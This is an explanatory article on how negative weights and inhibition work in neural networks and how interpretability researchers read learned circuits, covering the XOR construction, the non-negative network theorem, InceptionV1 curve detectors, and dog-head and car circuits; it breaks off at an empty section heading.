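# Negative weights and the readability of learned neural network circuits

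## What a negative weight does and why networks need it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using many small units that all do the same kind of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what each unit does, adjusting millions or billions of them until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The resulting network usually works without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that takes trained networks apart and looks for procedures in them that a person could follow.

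Most of those numbers are weights, which set how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's activity, and a negative weight lowers it. About half of all weights are negative, and these are harder to interpret. If wheels and windows raise a unit's activity, we can easily guess that it detects cars, but if fur lowers the same unit's activity, it is less obvious what fur has to do with cars.

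### One unit, and what inhibits it

A unit, or neuron, takes a list of numbers x1, x2, ..., xn, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the products together with one further number, the bias:

z = b + w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn

It then passes the sum z through an activation function. The simplest in common use is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

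Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, which a ReLU would pass on unchanged. If the third weight is changed to −0.9, the sum drops to 0.69. Raising the third input from 0.1 to 1 then lowers the sum to −0.12, so the ReLU outputs zero. Raising that input further leaves the output at zero but makes the unit harder to switch back on. To do so, the first input has to rise from 0.5 to above 1.1 when the third input is 1, and to above 5.6 when it is 2.

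Researchers use terms from neuroscience to describe this, saying that the first two inputs excite the unit and the third inhibits it. The bias does neither, because it doesn't depend on the input. A negative bias sets a fixed threshold that excitation has to exceed.

In the 1943 model of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, the ancestor of today's units, a single active inhibitory input kept a unit silent however much excitation arrived. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) points out that the later weighted sum is equivalent to this only if the negative weights are large enough to reproduce the veto on every input that can occur. In a modern network, other inputs can usually outweigh an inhibitory one, so a negative weight looked at alone gives little idea of when it matters.

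### From units to circuits

Each layer of units takes the outputs of earlier layers as its input. In image networks, most layers are convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. If the grid is 5 by 5, 25 weights connect an earlier detector to a later one, each with its own sign. The earlier detector might excite the later one when it fires on the left of the grid and inhibit it when it fires on the right, so the position of the negative weights matters as much as how many there are.

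Much of the vocabulary for describing such links comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study mainly of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. Directions are needed because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, apparently because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

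Sometimes the connection of interest is between units that are not in adjacent layers. InceptionV1 often splits a convolution into two steps with a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and display the product, called the expanded weights, noting that this ignores the ReLU. If unit A inhibits B, and B inhibits C, the expanded weight from A to C is positive because the product of two negative weights is positive. Raising A does raise C, but only while B is active. Once B is at zero, A cannot lower it further, so raising A has no more effect on C through B.

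### What a network without negative weights cannot do

*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network loses a lot if it has no negative weights. The paper also mentions that some jellyfish have only excitatory connections between their neurons, yet can still swim slowly when feeding and fast when escaping.

The theorem assumes a feedforward, fully connected network with any number of layers of any width. Every weight is zero or positive, but the biases may take any value, including negative ones. The activation function acts on each unit separately, is non-linear, and never decreases as its input grows, as is true of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. For two inputs x and y, x ≤ y means that no component of x is larger than the matching component of y. The theorem is that if x ≤ y, then F(x) ≤ F(y), where F is the function the network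 computes and the second inequality also holds component by component.

The proof takes one layer at a time. For any unit in the first layer, the sum on y minus the sum on x is

w1(y1 − x1) + w2(y2 − x2) + ... + wn(yn − xn)

since the bias cancels. Every term is a non-negative weight times a non-negative difference, so the sum on y cannot be the smaller one, and a non-decreasing activation function keeps the two in order. The outputs of the first layer therefore stand in the same relation as the inputs did. The second layer preserves it in turn, and so on to the end.

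XOR, or "exclusive or", breaks this rule. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each step from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1) raises one input, so a network F without negative weights must have F(0,0) ≤ F(1,0) ≤ F(1,1). The XOR values for these inputs are 0, 1 and 0, which violates the second inequality.

Universal approximation is the classical result that ordinary networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as desired. Wang and colleagues conclude that non-negative networks lack this property. For some continuous function f on such a domain and some ε > 0, every non-negative network differs from f by at least ε at some point. Their example is f = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 on the unit square, which equals XOR at the corners.

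How bad is the miss? It is at least one half. If F(1,0) is one half or less, the network is wrong by at least that much at (1,0), where the answer is 1. If F(1,0) is more than one half, then so is F(1,1), where the answer is 0. And a network that ignores its input and always outputs one half does no worse than this anywhere on the square. Judged by its largest error, then, no non-negative network of any size beats a constant guess. (Wang and colleagues remark that the same logic works for ε above 0.5. The constant guess shows that it does not, but the theorem needs only one ε, so the slip is harmless.)

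Without negative weights, a network loses ordinary functions as well as toy ones like XOR. A single output can't indicate whether x1 is greater than x2, because it would have to fall as x2 rose. Nor can it distinguish mid-grey from both black and white, because it would have to rise and then fall as brightness increased. Wang and colleagues prove general versions of both limits and show that the theorem also covers convolutions, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) and skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one).

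### XOR by hand

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, even with negative weights. Dehghani gives a short proof. Suppose the unit fires when w1x1 + w2x2 reaches a threshold θ. Firing on (1,0) and (0,1) requires w1 ≥ θ and w2 ≥ θ, and not firing on (0,0) requires θ > 0. Then w1 + w2 ≥ 2θ > θ, so the unit also fires on (1,1), where XOR is 0.

Two hidden units and one output are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

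h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2h2

Jurafsky and Martin present this network, following a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version has another ReLU on the output, which doesn't change any of the four answers. The table also shows the outputs when the weight from h2 is −1 instead of −2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
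| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit h2 is active only when both inputs are on, so its weight affects only the last row. Without a connection from h2, the output is the number of active inputs (0, 1, 1, 2). A weight of −1 lowers the 2 to 1, so the network computes "or". A weight of −2 lowers it to 0, so the network computes "one but not both".

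One way to compute XOR without negative weights is to give the network the complement of each input as well, n1 = 1 − x1 and n2 = 1 − x2. Then ReLU(x1 + n2 − 1) + ReLU(n1 + x2 − 1) computes XOR, but only because the subtraction was done in preparing the inputs. Another way is to use two outputs, "yes" = h1 and "no" = 2h2 + 0.5, and choose the higher. "Yes" is higher when one input is on (1 to 0.5), and "no" is higher when neither is on (0.5 to 0) or both are (2.5 to 2). Each score is non-decreasing, as the theorem requires, but comparing two scores is itself a subtraction. Wang and colleagues write that their limits on classification extend easily to problems with several classes. That seems right if each class has an output with a fixed threshold, but most classifiers choose the class with the highest score, and for those the claim seems wrong.

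So the theorem is best taken as showing that some part of the system must let an increase in one quantity reduce another. In ordinary networks, negative weights do this. *Thermodynamic Networks* (2026) gives an example from physics, using a model of reservoirs joined by quantum dots. When every link was confined to a regime in which the output can only rise with each input, training on XOR stalled at a non-zero error. Allowing a single link outside that regime was enough to solve it.

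### Ablation and attribution

Ablation measures what a component does by replacing its output with a fixed value, running the network again and recording what changes. Fixing h2 at zero raises the output on (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three rows unchanged, so h2 suppresses the output only on that input. The result depends on the value chosen, however. Over the four inputs h2 averages 0.25, and fixing it there gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so h2 now appears to affect every row. In large networks, later components may also respond to the change and partly make up for it. The experiment then shows how the network behaves without the component, but may understate the component's ordinary contribution.

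For one input at a time, attribution divides a later value among the earlier units, giving each a positive or negative share. For a single weighted sum this is exact, because each unit's share is its activity multiplied by its weight. On (1,1), h1 contributes +2 and h2 contributes −2. On (1,0), h2 contributes nothing because it is inactive, although its weight, which applies to every input, is still −2. Further back, across ReLUs, attribution becomes an estimate. A common method multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. On (1,1) that slope is 1 − 2 = −1 for both inputs, so each receives −1. The total of −2 does not match the actual output of 0, because the bias inside h2 accounts for the other +2. Ablation agrees with the separate figures, since switching off either input alone raises the output by 1. But switching off both leaves the output at 0, whereas adding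 the figures would predict a rise of 2.

### The parts of a language model

A language model's software cuts text into tokens, usually words or fragments of words, and the model predicts the next one. The models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The paper gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space before it and two, "R" and "alph", without.

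In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token in the text becomes a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Some layers, called multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, consist of units like the ones above.

The others consist of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, mixes what it reads there in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The formula for the proportions never gives a negative number, so any subtraction a head does comes from the matrices that turn what it reads into what it writes. The theorem about non-negative networks does not cover attention,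 because more attention to one position means less for the others, which breaks the rule that increasing an input never decreases the output. Many language models, including GPT-2, also use an activation function called GELU, which breaks the same rule because it dips slightly before it rises.

In its final step, the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with six scores, the highest, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and the lowest, −1.5, becomes 0.0067, so a negative logit does not rule a token out. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so lowering one token's logit has the same effect as raising all the others by that amount.

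### When the sign of a weight means something

A ReLU unit's output is zero or positive, so a negative weight from it can only lower the receiving unit's sum or leave it unchanged. Calling the weight "inhibitory" therefore describes a fact about the network that relabelling cannot remove. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias can be offset by halving its outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. Reversing the signs of all these weights and the bias does change it, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

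Where activity can be negative as well as positive, a negative weight can raise the receiver's input. A weight of −2 from a sender at −3 adds 6. Suppose that some direction in the residual stream separates plural nouns from singular ones, with plural as the positive end. We could equally make singular the positive end. Every weight that writes to the direction or reads from it would then change sign, but the product of each write weight and read weight would stay the same, and so would the model's output. Yet a connection that had looked inhibitory would now look excitatory. Elhage and colleagues describe this freedom more generally. They say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one can rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior.

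Some statements about sign stay true when the labelling of a direction is reversed. If a component reads a direction and writes its negative back into the residual stream, it does so under either labelling, because the signs of what it reads and what it writes change together. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such components, including MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in strongly opposed directions. They tentatively suggest that these neurons clear information that earlier layers left in the stream. The sign of an effect on a logit also stays the same, because a decrease in a token's score can't be relabelled as an increase.

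It therefore helps to distinguish inhibition from suppression. Inhibition occurs when a negative weight lowers a unit's input sum. Suppression is the measured effect of an active component lowering another component's activity or an output's score, by any path. A component that sends a negative value through a positive weight suppresses the receiving unit without inhibiting it.

### Reading a circuit

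Reading a circuit means saying in words what it computes, based on its features and weights. Olah and colleagues hold that a weight becomes meaningful once one knows the features it connects, and that one can often read a whole procedure from the weights this way. The XOR network seems an easy case. Someone who noted only which units were on or off would call h1 "or", since it is on whenever either input is, and h2 "and", since it is on only when both are. They would report that the circuit computes "or" and that the negative weight cancels it when both inputs are on.

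This reading is good but slightly wrong. If h1 were "or", its value on (1,1) would be 1, and a weight of −1 would cancel it. The table shows that a weight of −1 leaves an output of 1. h1 is actually a count, which is 2 on (1,1), so the weight has to be −2. Changing the weight exposed the mistake, which the network's correct answers could not have done. Correct answers are weak evidence for how a circuit works in any case, since quite different circuits can compute the same function. Olah and colleagues propose much the same standard, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

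Two questions are therefore worth asking about any circuit that someone claims to have read. First, what do the negative weights do? Answering this means naming the inputs on which they change the result and saying what the circuit would compute without them. Second, what observation would show the reading to be wrong, and has anyone looked for it?

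## Curve detectors: a circuit that could be read from its weights

The XOR network is easy to read partly because a person chose its weights, whereas InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons, learned its weights in training. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They found that the connections were orderly and often symmetrical, not the mess they had expected. The clearest example involves a small family of neurons that respond to curves.

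They described it in the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. The opening article makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that people can rigorously study and understand circuits too. The third, which the article calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

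Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative and compare them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Universality had the least support. The team had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared the features and weights closely. The curve circuit mostly tests the other two claims.

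### From small curves to large ones

The curve detectors are in an early layer of InceptionV1 called mixed3b. Each one responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, in its own preferred orientation. They get their main input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects the full detector for an arch, a curve that bulges upwards, to an early detector for small arches. The positive weights form an arch, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. Each weight applies to the early detector's activity at the matching position, so the full detector's sum rises when small arch-like pieces lie along a larger arch. If the early detector prefers a slightly tilted arch, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the large curve tilts the same way.

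Cups are arches turned upside down. The weights from an early cup detector to the full arch detector also follow the line of the arch, but they are negative, so a cup-shaped piece anywhere along that line lowers the sum.

The full cup detector has the same arrangement turned by 180 degrees. Cup pieces excite it, arch pieces inhibit it, and both sets of weights lie along a cup. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) display sixteen grids of weights connecting curve detectors at four orientations, spaced 90 degrees apart. The four grids that connect matching orientations are excitatory, and the others are inhibitory. They say they picked these four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the display shows the pattern clearly but is a poor guide to how clean a typical curve detector's weights are.

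### What the inhibition adds

Arches and cups are easy to confuse from a small piece, because the line is horizontal at both the top of an arch and the bottom of a cup. The early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, as a cup is from an arch, but the full detectors do not.

An example with invented numbers shows how negative weights could remove this weak response. Suppose the early arch detector outputs 1 for a strong arch and 0.3 for a strong cup, the early cup detector outputs 0.3 for a strong arch and 1 for a strong cup, and a faint curve scales both outputs down. The last two columns give the full arch detector's sum, first with only a weight of 1 from the early arch detector, and then with an added weight of −1 from the early cup detector.

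| Image | Early arch detector | Early cup detector | Sum without inhibition | Sum with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arch | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Faint arch | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Strong cup | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Without inhibition, a faint arch and a strong cup give the same sum, so any bias that excludes the cup also excludes the arch. Subtracting the early cup detector's output makes the cup's sum negative while the arch's stays positive, and the ReLU then outputs zero for the cup. The subtraction also somewhat weakens the response to real arches. The negative weights therefore let the detector compare orientations instead of only measuring how much curve-like material is present, which is all it could do with positive weights and a threshold.

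The behavior of the real neurons fits this. When the researchers sorted images by one curve detector's sum before the ReLU, the images with sums near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs. The images with the most negative sums showed curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. If such curves merely failed to excite the detector, they should not have pushed the sum lower than images without any curve did.

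### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

This account of the weights depends on the names given to the neurons they connect. If "arch detector" is the wrong name, the account is wrong too. Olah and colleagues therefore offer seven arguments for the name, four of which do not use the weights.

One method is feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image, step by step, to make a neuron fire more strongly. For curve detectors, the result is reliably a curve. The program adds things to the image only because they raise the neuron's activity, so curves can't merely accompany the real cause, as they might in photographs. But the method shows only what excites the neuron most, and something quite different could still excite it weakly.

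Dataset examples help fill that gap. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, and the ImageNet photographs that strongly excite a curve detector contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that excite it moderately contain imperfect curves or curves in slightly wrong orientations. But a photograph with a curve also contains much else, any of which might be exciting the detector.

To remove clutter, the researchers drew synthetic curves with chosen orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The detectors fired only near the expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. These tests rule out only the alternatives that the researchers thought to draw.

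The joint tuning argument is based on rotating photographs that excited one detector. As the photographs turned, that detector's activity gradually faded and the activity of the detector for the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. It is weaker evidence of what that thing is, because any property that rotates with a curve would give the same result.

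The remaining three arguments use the weights. The feature implementation argument is that the incoming weights amount to a sensible way of detecting curves, with no sign of anything else that would make the neurons fire. However, the researchers don't understand the role of many smaller weights, which weakens this argument. The feature use argument is that detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer take input from the curve detectors in the expected way. This makes it unlikely that the network uses the neurons mainly for something else, but a neuron with a second, rarer meaning could feed the same circle detector. The last argument is that the researchers were able to rebuild the circuit by hand.

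This reasoning is partly circular, since the names justify the reading of the weights, which then helps justify the names. The circularity seems tolerable because feature visualization and drawn curves would support the names without anyone inspecting the weights. Olah and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every other stimulus that makes these neurons fire, but they conclude that any such stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect. They also note that the detectors prefer different colours on the two sides of a curve and respond slightly to lines perpendicular to it, so "curve detector" is shorthand even by their own account.

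### Writing the circuit by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, made a curve-detecting network without training it. According to Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the network has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program set its weights. Olah calls it a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for a new version of a program written from a description of what the original does, without copying its code. Here the description was the researchers' own account of how InceptionV1 builds up curves, starting near the pixels.

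They then showed both networks drawn curves of varying radius and orientation and compared the responses. The handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across that range.

This is a much harder test than a plausible description. A sentence such as "similar curves excite and opposing curves inhibit" doesn't specify how strong each effect is or where in the grid it occurs. A program has to specify both, so a wrong strength shows up in the output, as it did in the XOR network. A curve detector would respond to curves facing the wrong way if it had too little inhibition, and might not respond to faint curves if it had too much.

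A successful rebuild shows that the procedure, as the researchers understood it, is enough to detect curves in roughly the way the learned neurons do, but it can't establish by itself that InceptionV1 uses the same procedure. The inference is stronger than it would be for an arbitrary imitation, because the handmade network follows the intermediate steps that the researchers had identified in the real one, and those steps have visible counterparts in the learned weights. Still, a comparison on drawn curves covers only a narrow range of inputs. Photographs contain textures, colours and overlapping objects, and the small unexplained weights would be most likely to matter there. A stronger test would replace the learned neurons with the handmade ones and measure how well the whole network still classifies photographs.

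Editing weights tests a reading more selectively, because it can show which part is wrong. Olah and colleagues make this their standard for falsifiability. They contrast it with benchmarks and user studies, two common ways of judging interpretability research, which mostly measure whether a method is useful, not whether its findings are true. Statements about a small circuit can be checked, and if the circuit is small enough, checking them becomes a matter of mathematics. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such statements cover far less than the behaviour of the whole network.

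This reading of the curve circuit leads to specific predictions. If we set the weights from the early cup detector to the full arch detector to zero, the response to arches should grow slightly, and a weak response to strong cups should appear. If we instead swap the two grids, so that cup pieces excite the detector and arch pieces inhibit it, the best stimulus should be a scalloped shape, with small cups arranged along a larger arch, because the excitation would still lie along an arch. To get a proper cup detector, we would also have to turn both grids by 180 degrees. Predicting this correctly requires knowing the positions of the weights as well as their signs.

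The seven arguments, as Olah and colleagues outline them, test the detector as a whole, and none isolates the negative weights in this way. The edit that Olah reports was made elsewhere in InceptionV1. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, which confirms what the neuron is for but doesn't test how the weights into it work.

### Why these weights were readable

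Researchers had already labelled the neurons at both ends of the curve circuit, an advantage most circuits lack. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a trained network to a compiled computer program, in which the weights are like instructions and the neurons are like unlabelled memory locations. A reader cannot interpret an instruction to subtract location 147 from location 379 without knowing what the two locations hold.

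By 2020, on Olah's count, the team had good explanations for about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers, where the curve detectors are. Being in an early layer also makes their names easier to check. Asked how one can trust the names given to neurons, Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, answered that one can justify each name by the weights and names in the layer before, and continue back to the image if necessary. This takes only a few steps for a curve detector but would take many more for a neuron near the output, with a chance of error at each step.

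Convolution also makes the weights easier to visualise. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a two-dimensional grid of weights, which can be viewed as a small picture. In the curve circuit, the negative weights in this picture form a recognisable curve. In the XOR network, each connection is a single number, so there is no shape to recognise.

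The third advantage is symmetry. A function f is equivariant under a transformation g if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that it makes no difference whether we transform the input first or the output afterwards. For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, rotating the image around a point should have the same effect as passing each detector's activity to the detector for the correspondingly rotated curve. This is only approximately true, since some such families have gaps. The matching rule for the weights is

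W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are neurons at particular positions and T rotates both of them. After reading the weights of the arch detector, we can therefore predict those of the cup detector before looking. If the band of negative weights were an accident of training, there would be no reason for it to reappear, correctly turned, in the other detectors. Symmetry can't catch a mistake about the whole family, however. If every name in the family were wrong in the same way, the weights would still rotate.

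Olah and colleagues also trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which they forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because they made no effort to tune it, but it learned analogues of the curve detectors and of several other families. They describe this as a successful prediction of interpretability. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the evidence is that training again produced a curve detector to copy.

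*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) partly explains why an ordinary network would develop symmetrical weights without being forced to. It proves that if a network as a whole respects a symmetry, then some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer respecting a symmetry too. The proof assumes that the network's parameters are identifiable, which roughly means that the function determines the weights apart from harmless relabelling. But a classifier trained on upright photographs doesn't have to give the same output when they are turned upside down, so the theorem probably explains InceptionV1's left-right mirrored neurons better than its rotated curve detectors.

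### The weights that the reading leaves out

Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights. There are too many small weights to inspect, and the researchers say they don't know how much these matter. Fifty weights of 0.02 can have as much effect as one weight of 1 if all fifty inputs are equally active. Small weights with mixed signs and unrelated inputs will mostly cancel out. But if the inputs tend to be active together and the signs agree, the small weights could add up to a second cause of firing, or a second source of inhibition, that no picture of the largest weights would show.

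Another difficulty is that the 5 by 5 grids in the curve circuit are expanded weights, so they ignore a ReLU. A narrow intermediate layer sits between the early and the full detectors, and Voss and colleagues skip it because its neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

A negative number in such a grid shows the direction of an effect but not its limit. If the early cup detector excites an intermediate neuron that inhibits the arch detector, stronger cup activation always produces more inhibition, but the inhibition has a limit if the cup detector inhibits an intermediate neuron that excites the arch detector. The approximation evidently works well enough for the curve detectors to guide a reimplementation, though it completely hides strong connections for some object-boundary detectors.

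### Missing detectors, or one continuous curve

The early work also relied on individual neurons having individual meanings. Olah and colleagues wrote that the curve detectors jointly span all orientations, but later work found gaps in that coverage. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activity x as

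x ≈ b + f1(x)d1 + f2(x)d2 + ...

where each d is a direction in the layer and each f says how strongly that direction is present. A penalty during training keeps most of the f values at zero on any one input. In mixed3b the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were neurons to describe.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, and found that it split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an artifact of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened.

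If one neuron represents two curves, the same early detector may need to inhibit one and excite the other. The neuron has only one grid of weights from that detector, so the grid combines the inhibition and the excitation, which matters for reading its negative weights. Olah argues more generally that one can't really know what the weights are doing without understanding superposition.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey. The main experiments covered only one of the parallel branches that make up the layer. In a later check across all the branches, no feature was confined to the branch where curve detectors concentrate, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its weight there. That figure counts only the neurons that contribute positively to a feature, so it does not show where the negative contributions are.

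In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) doubt that separate curve detectors are the right unit. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a block of several directions, so that it can record a position as well as a strength. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn. On their account, the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of this loop. A method built to find such blocks is somewhat likely to find them, but the loop's internal structure is informative. It consists mostly of three waves, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn and account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation.

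Those figures suggest a different way to see the inhibition. Assume for simplicity that the three waves trace circles in separate planes. The similarity between the block's activity for two curves an angle d apart is then

0.59 cos d + 0.18 cos 2d + 0.12 cos 3d

which is 0.89 for matching curves, −0.18 for curves at right angles, and −0.53 for opposing ones. A later neuron whose weights matched the block's activity for an arch would therefore receive excitation from arches and inhibition from the other three orientations, which are the same signs as in the sixteen grids. Fel and colleagues analysed activity and not weights, so this is only a conjecture about the circuit. If it is right, the excitation from similar curves and the inhibition from opposing ones are the high and low parts of a single pattern, which looks like two mechanisms because the network samples it at a few orientations.

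## Dog heads, cars and object boundaries: where reading gets harder

Some other circuits in InceptionV1 lack the advantages that made the curve circuit readable. The dog-head circuit spans four layers, the car detector feeds neurons that mostly respond to dogs, and the weights used to detect object boundaries cancel when multiplied together.

### Two pathways for dog heads

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues describe one such neuron, which fires for a dog's head whichever way the head faces, and the circuit leading to that neuron. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Other neurons then receive excitation from both pathways.

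The researchers call this pattern "unioning over cases", because the network detects two cases separately and then responds to either. They were somewhat surprised that training could produce it. A neuron excited by eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also fire for heads facing both ways, without two pathways, but it would fire for a jumble of those parts as well. In the real circuit, the neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. Where the pathways join, the excitatory weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so the two snouts converge on the same point.

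A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let p be the evidence for a left-facing head at some place in the image, q the evidence for a right-facing one, and k the strength of the inhibition:

left = ReLU(p − kq)

right = ReLU(q − kp)

head = left + right

| p | q | head, k = 0 | head, k = 0.5 | head, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
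| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the last neuron adds up the evidence. With full-strength inhibition it computes XOR, and with half-strength inhibition it computes "or". Olah and colleagues write only that the circuit has "some XOR like properties", which would fit any inhibition strength k above 0.5, where both kinds of evidence together produce a weaker response than either alone. Evidence from two dogs far apart in a photograph would not cancel, because each grid of weights covers a limited area. The inhibition matters when evidence for both directions appears in nearly the same place, as it might in a jumble of parts.

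If this reading is right, setting the negative weights between the pathways to zero should barely change the response to a clear profile but increase the response to images that mix left-facing and right-facing parts. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account in a later article by editing weights. Olah removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, but that does not test this prediction. Some parts of the head also affect the later detectors without going through either pathway, so even setting the negative weights to zero might have only a small effect.

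Checking the neurons' names takes more work here than it did for curves, because a short program can draw a curve at any angle but a synthetic dog's head needs a three-dimensional model. Feature visualization still helps, although its image for the final neuron has a geometry no real dog could have.

Using negative weights to make a detector more specific was the first recurring pattern, or motif, that the team found. Olah and colleagues credit it to Gabriel Goh in their author contributions note, which describes it only as "using negative weights for specialization". The simplest case is probably left = ReLU(p − kq), which subtracts the evidence for the nearest alternative from a detector that responds a little too broadly. The dog-head circuit does this twice, once in each direction.

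### A car detector and the connections it leaves out

In mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its area and wheels at the bottom. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues treated the weights from all the inputs at each position in the neuron's grid as one direction and generated an image that excites that direction. These images also show windows above wheels. Positive weights are enough to favour this arrangement, but a misplaced wheel can count against a car only if some weights at the wrong positions are negative.

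The usual diagram of this circuit has three inputs, for windows, wheels and car bodies. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies leaving out all the other connections, and how much of the neuron's behaviour remains without them. They also point out that the diagram doesn't explain how earlier layers detect a wheel.

Their method deletes connections and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so any circuit it finds was already in the trained network. Each connection is a grid of weights. To score one, they multiply its activity by the slope of the chosen feature with respect to that activity, ignore the sign, and add up the results over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They keep the connections with the highest scores and measure how well the feature's responses after the deletions correlate with its original responses.

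In AlexNet, an older image classifier, this reduced the 12,864 connections leading to one neuron to just 13, and the neuron's responses still correlated highly with the originals. Other neurons lost their original responses quickly as connections were removed, so a small diagram can describe one neuron accurately but be badly wrong about another. Scores based only on the size of the weights did worse, so reading a circuit from its largest weights, as Voss and colleagues generally did, may be unreliable.

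Correlation can miss lost inhibition, however. If a connection lowers a neuron's sum by the same amount on every photograph, deleting it leaves the correlation between the old and new sums at exactly 1, even though the neuron may now fire when it should be silent. Hamblin and colleagues also take the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit with perfectly inverted responses would also score 1. A better check on the negative weights would use images chosen to trigger false alarms, such as a wheel above a window.

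### Cars stored in dog neurons

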